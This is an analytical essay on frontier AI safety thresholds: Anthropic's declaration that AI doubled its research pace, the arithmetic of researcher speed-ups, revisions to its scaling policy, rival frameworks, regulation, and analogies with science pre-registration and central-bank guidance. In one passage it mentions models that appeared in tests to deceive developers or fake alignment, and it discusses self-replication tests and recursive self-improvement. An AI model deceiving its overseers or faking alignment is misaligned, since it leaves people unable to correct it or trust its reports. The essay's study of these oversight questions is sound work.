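A model's benchmark score reflects research finished months before. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that much of its evidence was "derived from lagging indicators". Outsiders see the results later still, because they have to wait for a release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, which one could argue for from public models alone. By his account, the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's recent system cards, to about 1.9.

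The words "or expect" are a sensible remedy for the delay, but they replace a measurement with a forecast. METR could check Anthropic's past scores, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. In the prospectus, Anthropic doesn't name those models or state how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the November declaration was cautious, accurate or late.

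The evidence as a whole makes a substantial acceleration likely and a doubling about as likely as not. It is too weak to show whether Anthropic was past the threshold on any given date.

### What a doubling would mean for researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In the policy's own example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a 9-fold gain overall. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithmic efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

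Progress on algorithms also has two inputs, the work of researchers and the computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb–Douglas model:

progress on algorithms ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to become two to three times faster, a range that allows for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, the required labour speed-up is the square of this, or four to nine times.

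She then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Researchers who move faster also use up the easy discoveries faster, so they need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. Her best guess is that after some months they would need a speedup of about ten times. She compares this to a bubble in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because large teams waste a lot of effort on coordination.

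The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. With the policy's example and Cotra's square rule, before any adjustment for harder ideas, METR's various estimates imply very different things:

| Overall rate of progress, compared with before | Necessary speed-up in algorithms | Necessary speed-up in labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic's index) | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
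| 2 times (the threshold) | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times (top of METR's range) | 5 times | 25 times |

The assumption about computing power matters as much. Tripling algorithmic progress takes only about 4.8 times the labour if labour has an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, but 39 times if the exponent is 0.3.

Cotra found some support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, since staff voted with emoji and were judging their own productivity. Anthropic's engineers also contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this figure almost certainly an overstatement of the real gain, because it counts lines of code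 regardless of quality.

The same arithmetic gives anyone who doubts a tenfold speed-up of researchers a reason to doubt that AI has doubled the rate of progress. In April 2026, when people were discussing a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* set out a strict test, under which a fourfold gain would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. The essay rated this as very unlikely. If that was right, either the help from AI more than doubled in the following six months or the index exaggerates the acceleration.

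Some evidence supports the first explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. However, experiments that are quicker to set up still have to wait for computing power, and many don't produce useful results. Cotra stresses that a labour speed-up substantially above or below tenfold is plausible.

If faster AI research produces AI that speeds up research even more, Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. This forecast is much less certain than her claim about researchers, because it depends on the trend continuing as well as the measurement being right. But it explains why the policy's fourth condition, that even faster progress must seem likely, is the most worrying.

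### The same pace under other companies' rules

Other companies would judge Anthropic's situation differently. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for AI research if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, relative to a 2024 baseline. OpenAI promises to halt at the "Critical" level, which requires either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or, for several months, improvements as large as a model generation in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for AI use that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and another for models that can fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost.

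| Rule | Speed-up it requires | Would "about twice as fast" meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | 2 times, observed or expected | Borderline |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | 5 times, for several months | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level | "Substantial", with no number | Arguably |

OpenAI's rule is easier to apply because it specifies a baseline year, gives an example of a model generation and requires the pace to last. A factor of five is also large enough that errors like those in METR's estimates would seldom matter. But the warning would come late, and OpenAI itself calls this measure a lagging indicator. By Cotra's method, a fivefold acceleration with an ordinary supply of computing power would require algorithmic progress nine times as fast and a labour speed-up of 81 times. A company that waited for it would go through several months of extremely rapid change before it had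 to stop. The other alternative, the superhuman agent, might provide earlier warning, but it shares the problems of Anthropic's replacement test.

Mowshowitz thought METR's findings were consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying about their own research. If AI doubled the pace of research at both companies, only one of them would have crossed its threshold.

### What Anthropic owes

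According to the August report, Anthropic planned to complete four measures by the time its models reached the threshold. It would carry out ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers. It would keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, including threats from employees and the models. It would systematically test its models' goals and behaviour. And its own testers would become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined.

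In August, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was not close to completing the four measures, and that they would be too little even if it did. The measures were due when the threshold was crossed, so declaring it crossed on the basis of expectations also brought the deadline forward. In the November prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and that further reports would follow. None of the four measures requires Anthropic to pause or slow its research. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as a strong argument that not even the chief executive could misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations on its own, because its rivals might not follow them.

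Crossing the threshold could trigger one firmer duty. Whenever a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important evidence, Anthropic must have at least one outside reviewer examine a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the AI research threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that its *rate of progress* met the threshold but that its newest released model did not. One could read this to mean that no model is highly capable and no review is required. That reading is possible because the policy defines the threshold partly by the pace of research but applies the duty to individual models. Anthropic may well arrange a review anyway, since it had already invited METR in without being obliged to.

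Mowshowitz had predicted in August that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The first step went better than he predicted, because Anthropic declared that the threshold had been crossed even though it had room to argue otherwise.

On 18 November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, Nobel laureates and a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. They called for curbs on Anthropic's political influence and condemned its "reckless bid for technological dominance". The institute accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing towards it. It contrasted a September statement by the company's chief executive,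 Dario Amodei, that such work should go ahead "very carefully, if at all", with Anthropic's own account of handing a growing share of AI development to AI. It also accused the company of removing important tripwires, which fairly describes what happened to the junior-researcher threshold.

The institute based its case on the 2 November wording that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days before the institute published, Anthropic had declared the threshold met, and its critics did not mention the declaration.

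## Why do companies rewrite their thresholds, and who could hold them to one?

By the time Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI research, it had revised that threshold four times in just over two years. In the latest revision, in July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", or turn into something measurable.

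That may well be an honest correction. But a company that can revise its own threshold at any time can also do so because keeping it has become expensive, and its published explanation may look much the same either way.

### The commitment problem

A company that promises to pause if one of its models becomes dangerous enough gains trust and recruits straight away, but doesn't have to give anything up until that happens. By then it has had most of the benefit, and only the sacrifice is left. Economists call this a commitment problem, because a company with good reason to make a promise may no longer have good reason to keep it when it falls due.

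Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that has crossed a dangerous threshold. Each can pause to build safeguards or continue. The invented numbers below are what each outcome is worth to each company, including its profits and its share of the harm from a disaster:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
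| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a joint pause (3 each) to a race (1 each), so both would gladly promise in advance to pause. But when the time comes to pause, A does better by continuing, whether or not B pauses. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true of B, so both continue and get 1 each.

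A penalty for breaking the promise can change the result. If fines or lost reputation lower a company's payoff by 2, continuing is worth only 2 when the other company pauses and −1 when it doesn't, so pausing is better in both cases.

A conditional promise can also work. If each company pauses only while the other does, and each can quickly check on the other, neither can get the 4 from continuing alone, and both will prefer the 3 from a joint pause to the 1 from a race. But this requires both companies to want a joint pause. If B thinks the danger is exaggerated and values a joint pause at only 0.5, B would rather race, and will continue even when A pauses unless the penalty is greater than 3.5.

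### From a promise to a recommendation

In its first policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements for more capable models. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic called the promise to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government.

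The 2023 policy already ruled out rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe by building AI recklessly.

Over the next two and a half years, Anthropic relaxed several of its promises:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Early signs that a model can copy itself and survive unaided lead to more tests, and no longer to ASL-3 safeguards | At the level it had chosen, the ability did not call for those safeguards |
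| October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months, instead of every three | The shorter interval led to rushed tests |
| March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below | Dangerous abilities do not fall neatly into levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | The main danger at this level is users who get past the safeguards, not theft |
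| February 2026 | No more general promise to pause, and the strictest safeguards become recommendations to the industry | A company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe |

Each of these reasons has some merit, and Anthropic also added duties, including regular reports on the risks from its unreleased models. But some of the changes came when the old promises were about to become burdensome to keep. The two changes in spring 2025 came shortly before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Before Anthropic doubled the testing interval, it had missed the old deadline by three days, a trivial lapse that it disclosed itself.

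The change about insiders shows how hard it is to judge a revision by the official reason for it. Anthropic said the danger did not warrant the protection. Holden Karnofsky, who was advising the company on the policy, later wrote that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both statements can be true, but only Anthropic's is a reason to think the weaker standard was safe enough.

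Version 3.0, in February 2026, made the largest change. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks every leading developer should do. The recommendations for all developers are much stricter, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if a careful developer stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

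Anthropic gave other reasons besides finding its thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected. It thought that the American government had turned away from safety and towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the safeguards it had in mind might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which no developer can yet secure a model against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

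What remains of the promise to delay depends on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions.
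- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

These are the kind of conditional promises that can work in the example above, but neither promise to delay applies in a close race with at least one careless rival. The gap is deliberate, because Anthropic thinks pausing alone in that situation would do harm. Since April 2026 the policy has included a reminder that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances too, and the current version adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the risk report needs explicit approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to represent the public interest.

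OpenAI had adopted its own escape clause in April 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

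### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky, who had proposed tripwires and if-then commitments before he joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that the old policy was distorting Anthropic's view of its own models. If the company had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to protect the model from state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to do that in time without pausing or slowing down alone, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it.

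This is his best argument, and it applies wherever the people who judge whether a threshold has been crossed also bear the burden of responding. The more they would lose by finding a crossing, the less anyone should trust them when they report none. The events of November 2026 fit this account, since Anthropic declared a crossing when doing so no longer obliged it to stop. But one could equally conclude that companies should keep the burdensome response and let somebody else make the judgment.

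He also argues that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. In 2025, Anthropic needed many departments with other priorities to help make its models resist jailbreaks, and he believes it would not have managed this without a public goal. The higher safety levels had no such effect because they were so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or carry on with ordinary improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Version 3.0 therefore requires a published "roadmap" of safety goals, which Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.

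Karnofsky rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the current race. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, as developer B does when it values a joint pause at only 0.5. If he is right, Anthropic cannot bring about a joint pause by setting an example or making a conditional offer. He declined to name the companies, so his claim is hard to check.

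Karnofsky adds that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies. He helped METR develop them in 2023, mainly to spur companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. Under METR's original proposal, a company could go ahead because of its rivals only if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften this requirement. He expects companies to spend a long time unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high, and thinks an alarm raised in that period would look like crying wolf.

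### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The evidence mostly supports Karnofsky's critics about what Anthropic had led people to expect. Anthropic put its 2023 promise to pause in bold type. As late as May 2025, it described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, though he points out that the company always reserved the right to revise the policy.

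In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice, but he still considers it a broken promise that people had relied on. He quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, admitting that he and his colleagues had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they were, and that this deserves criticism. Habryka, also quoted there, sees it as consistent to think that Anthropic was right to drop an unworkable policy and that it should answer for having made the promise.

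Mowshowitz points out that public anger is the only penalty for breaking a voluntary promise, and Karnofsky treats that anger as a reason to promise less. In the example with two developers, this amounts to removing the penalty because it hurts. Karnofsky could reply that penalizing every revision also deters good ones. He reasonably wants people to judge each change on its merits, but outsiders often can't see the evidence they would need.

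In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) disliked the new version at first but then changed their minds. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could pause when the time came and fall behind. It could formally keep its promise to pause but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own model added little risk even if it added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option.

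They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would weaken their promises without publishing more in return. They thought Anthropic could have promised more without depending on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain capability level. Those suggestions deserve more attention than they got, because a company is much more likely to keep a promise that requires little sacrifice.

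Chris Painter of METR worried that without a fixed threshold that can halt development, danger might rise so gradually that no single moment sets off an alarm (reported by Time and quoted by Mowshowitz). A report every few months would describe each step, but no one would have to respond to it.

### Promises one might have made in 2020

One proposal for resisting the pressure companies now face is a "retroactive" if-then commitment. Companies would ask what they would have promised several years ago, before they had much to lose, and act on that now. In 2020, for instance, many people might have agreed to pause if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers or fake agreement with their aims. Models have since appeared to do this in tests. Because the proposal requires only that the behaviour look potentially dangerous, companies would stop until safety researchers agreed on a remedy and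 the companies had put it in place.

The obvious objection is that anyone who writes a 2020 promise today has the benefit of hindsight. They know which milestones AI has reached and can choose ones that would require a pause, while someone who opposes a pause can just as easily imagine a promise with a higher threshold. Neither version counts as much as a promise made without knowing how things would turn out.

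Documents from the time are a better guide, but they only partly support the proposal. Cremer and Whittlestone published 34 milestones in 2020, and AI has since reached several of them. But they offered their "canaries" as early warnings and did not tie them to a pause.

Anthropic's 2023 policy is a real example of an if-then commitment. It included a provisional test for models that might copy themselves and survive unaided, using tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger ASL-3. Anthropic downgraded this trigger a year later. Enforcing it now would change little, since Anthropic already applies ASL-3 safeguards to its leading models. Enforcing the broader promise to pause whenever safeguards fall behind would matter much more, but Anthropic never specified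 the safeguards for the higher levels in enough detail to show whether it has fallen behind.

Karnofsky's point about learning also applies here, because people in 2020 knew much less about language models and would have made some bad promises. So an old promise, real or imagined, shouldn't settle the matter, and is more useful as a test of the company's explanation. A company that departs from its promise should be able to name something it has learned about the danger, not just say that the promise has become expensive to keep.

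### Who else could decide?

Outside review is the mildest alternative to letting a company judge itself. Anthropic's policy gives reviewers 30 days to comment publicly on a risk report and bars them from having a financial interest in the company. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers, and it can request a review the policy would not otherwise require. But reviewers can't block anything. When METR disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning about AI research, it could only publish its disagreement.

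Governments have more power, but so far they have mostly left the thresholds to companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, apply to the largest developers. The European Union's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The White House accord of September 2026 and the Paris Call of November 2026 are voluntary. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and political figures launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for.

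| Measure | Does it fix a threshold? | Must a company keep its own? | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of Anthropic's reports | No | No, it only exposes the reasoning | Published criticism |
| SB 53 | No | Yes, until the company publishes a change | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | No | Broadly as in California | Fines |
| EU code of practice | No, each company defines its own risk levels | Yes, if it has signed | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
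| White House accord | None in the announced dates | Not directly, though auditors might check | Outside auditors |
| Paris Call | No | No, it mainly promises testing and shared alerts | Reputation |
| International red lines | They would | They would override it | Nothing yet |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes its thresholds, follow it, and not make materially false statements about whether it has done so. If the developer makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law makes it riskier to break a promise quietly, but a company can still legally drop a promise to pause if it explains why. A fine of $1 million is also tiny compared with the cost of halting work on a leading model.

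The EU code goes further. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable by criteria they have set in advance, and they must report to the EU's AI Office. The company still writes the criteria, but a regulator can question whether they are adequate.

Laws like these are only as strict as the promises they enforce. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a capability threshold at which the company would pause development. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause.

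Enforcement may also encourage companies to be vague, because it is hard to fine a company for breaking a vague promise. Anthropic already meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It has not said that the law influenced its February rewrite. But other companies could have a legal reason to turn their firmest promises into recommendations.

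The White House accord could provide someone whose job is to check on the companies, which the laws do not. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Until the standards appear, it is unclear whether the auditors will check that a company has kept to its thresholds or only that it has a safety team and the right procedures.

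The Paris Call is weaker. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the agreement leaves out several of the developers a cautious company would worry about most.

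International red lines would address the race more directly, because they could bind rivals in different countries. In early December 2026, less than a month before the campaign's deadline, governments had not agreed on any.

### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's argument for version 3.0 implies that someone should bind every developer at once. In March, Williams and Freund thought the company was doing less to bring this about than that argument required. In June, Amodei (2026) conceded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and the other measures Anthropic had supported were "not enough".

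On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or started to use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
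- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine every leading model, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
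- The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block a model would be the biggest change from current law, because the government would judge the risk and would not lose sales by stopping the model. This power would also remove much of the advantage of racing, at least among companies under the same law. Stanton reports that Amodei thinks a single careless company could endanger the public even if most others were careful. Amodei relies on export controls and better security to deal with Chinese developers. Those measures might slow them but would not make them pause.

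Amodei's principles leave the thresholds for later, so somebody would still have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk or a "significantly" more capable model. An agency would face the same ambiguous tests that Anthropic struggled with, and might come under political rather than commercial pressure. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which should help show how the agency reached its conclusions.

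Anthropic has started to follow some of the principles on its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on improving future ones. If it trained a new model every 90 days, the wait would lengthen the cycle by at most about 16%. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and said no incident had prompted the delay.

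The postponement is some evidence that a company can slow down without a binding promise. In February, Karnofsky doubted that a policy like Anthropic's would make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. A two-month delay is probably too short to settle either prediction. Anthropic also chose how long to wait, and nobody outside the company could have made it wait longer.

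The prospects for legislation are uncertain. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their leader in the Senate has called AI a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans may be willing to cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects President Trump to veto any regulation that passes. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds majority in both houses.

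## How have triggers agreed in advance fared in other fields?

AI companies have been making and revising their own promises for only a few years. People in other fields have been deciding beforehand what a result will mean, or what they will do about it, for much longer, with mixed success.

### Pre-registration in science

Researchers who pre-register a study publish the measure, the decision rule and the planned interpretation before they know the result. This is meant to stop them from choosing a convenient measure afterwards. Suppose a heart trial records twelve independent outcomes and the drug does nothing. Each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. If the researchers can then call that outcome the main one, a useless drug will look like a success about a quarter of the time.

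*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had declared their main outcome in a public registry before publication.

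The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the later trials. Twelve of the 25 showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the one declared in advance. If researchers had still been free to present those outcomes as their main results, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

But other things changed around 2000 along with registration, so the comparison can't isolate registration's effect. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few rival explanations. Trials compared drugs with placebos about as often in both periods, and industry funding, which was common in the later trials, should have made positive results more likely. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out that ordinary care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in running the trials.

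Many of the early trials also measured intermediate outcomes such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the number of deaths. This difference doesn't account for the fall, because trials whose main outcome was death or an illness such as a stroke show it too. Roughly 7 of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, but it probably contributed.

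Psychologists have a stricter version called a registered report. Before anyone collects data, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study. In 2021, Scheel and colleagues compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports with the first in each of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers, according to *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023). *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports the same percentages and gives the sample sizes.

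A gap of 52 points is hard to dismiss, but it has several possible causes. A registered report gets published even if the hypothesis fails, while an ordinary study with a disappointing result may never appear. Reviewers also improve the design of a registered report before the study begins. The two groups of papers were not matched by topic, and researchers may choose registered reports when they want to test an effect they already doubt.

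Ordinary pre-registration, without a journal's promise to publish, has a much weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered. Results were positive 69% of the time in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the others. The pre-registered studies had larger samples, which make real effects easier to detect, but adjusting for this did not change the finding. The comparison could still have missed a difference, because the researchers counted registered hypotheses in one group and nearly every reported result in the other.

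Studies from other fields suggest that the detail of the plan matters. Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed less p-hacking. In sports science, Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, found that 45% of pre-registered papers reported full support for their hypothesis, compared with 56% of other papers. Of the 134 pre-registered papers that stated a hypothesis, 93 had registered a different one or none.

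### Who checks the registered plan?

Even a detailed plan does little if nobody compares it with the published paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed a reporting standard that lets researchers change an outcome if they disclose the change.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough to need a correction under that standard. Researchers correctly reported 76% of their main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without saying that these were new.

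Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but took an average of 150 days. Some editors appeared not to know the requirements of the standard they had endorsed. *The New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report.

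Six weeks in five journals is a small sample, but the problem also appears in larger ones. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled reviews covering 6,314 studies and estimated that between 29% and 37% have a discrepancy in a main outcome. That estimate includes changes the researchers disclosed, which are much less worrying.

Comparing a published paper with only the latest version of its plan can also miss changes. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* examined 292 trials at German university hospitals. In 41, researchers had edited the registry entry after the study began, so the latest entry matched the published paper and the change was visible only in the entry's history. Researchers changed a main outcome after the start of the study in 55% of the trials, and made a major change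 in 23%.

Goldacre and colleagues also departed from their own plan by adding two outcomes at the end. They disclosed the additions in the paper, which is all the standard requires.

### The Bank of England's 7%

In August 2013, British interest rates had been at 0.5% for more than four years, and the Bank of England wanted to reassure people that it would not raise them too early in the recovery. Its Monetary Policy Committee announced that it did not intend to raise the rate at least until unemployment fell to 7%. Unemployment was then 7.8%, and according to City AM's *Bank of England rates unlikely to increase until second half of 2016*, reaching the threshold would take about 750,000 more jobs.

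The Bank of England wanted to measure slack, which is how much more the economy could produce without pushing up inflation. Slack can't be observed directly, so the Bank chose unemployment as the indicator. Its *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) gives sensible reasons for this choice: unemployment relates directly to slack, fluctuates less than some alternatives, seldom needs large revisions, and is widely understood.

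The Bank was also careful about what would follow. It called 7% a "threshold" rather than a "trigger", because reaching it would lead the committee to reconsider the rate, not automatically to raise it. It specified three "knockouts" that would cancel the guidance early:

- The committee thought inflation was more likely than not to be at least 2.5% in 18 to 24 months' time.
- People's expectations of inflation over the medium term were no longer close enough to the 2% target.
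- A separate committee at the Bank judged that low rates seriously threatened financial stability and that regulators could not contain the threat by other means.

Unemployment fell below 7% early in 2014, more than two years before the date in City AM's headline. In February 2014, with unemployment close to the threshold, the Bank replaced the single number with a broader assessment of slack in the economy. It did not raise interest rates above 0.5% until August 2018.

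The Bank had promised only not to raise rates before unemployment reached 7%, and it kept that promise. It had also said at the outset that unemployment could probably fall "materially lower" over time. Its later change of mind is more credible because it had stated this reservation before it saw the figures.

The 7% figure, however, worked badly as an indicator of slack. Carney, then the Bank's governor, had argued in a letter that the threshold was robust to uncertainty about productivity. If output per worker recovered quickly, unemployment would fall slowly and rates could stay low for longer, and "the opposite is also true". By that reasoning, a rapid fall in unemployment should have meant that the economy was running out of slack and rates had to rise sooner. But when unemployment did fall rapidly, the Bank concluded that the economy still had slack.

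Many people had read the threshold as more of a trigger than the Bank intended. In a survey cited in the Bank of England's *Minutes November 2013* (2013), most economists expected a rate rise within two quarters of unemployment reaching 7%. Even the short-term effect is doubtful. The announcement was supposed to discourage a premature rise in market interest rates, but they rose afterwards. The Bank of England's *Minutes September 2013* (2013) list several possible reasons, including strong economic data, rising American rates, and a threshold that may have been higher than some investors expected.

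Official statisticians measured unemployment, so the Bank couldn't dispute that the threshold had been reached. The broader assessment that replaced the threshold may well have been a better guide to the economy, but it was much harder for an outsider to check.

### The WHO's pandemic phases

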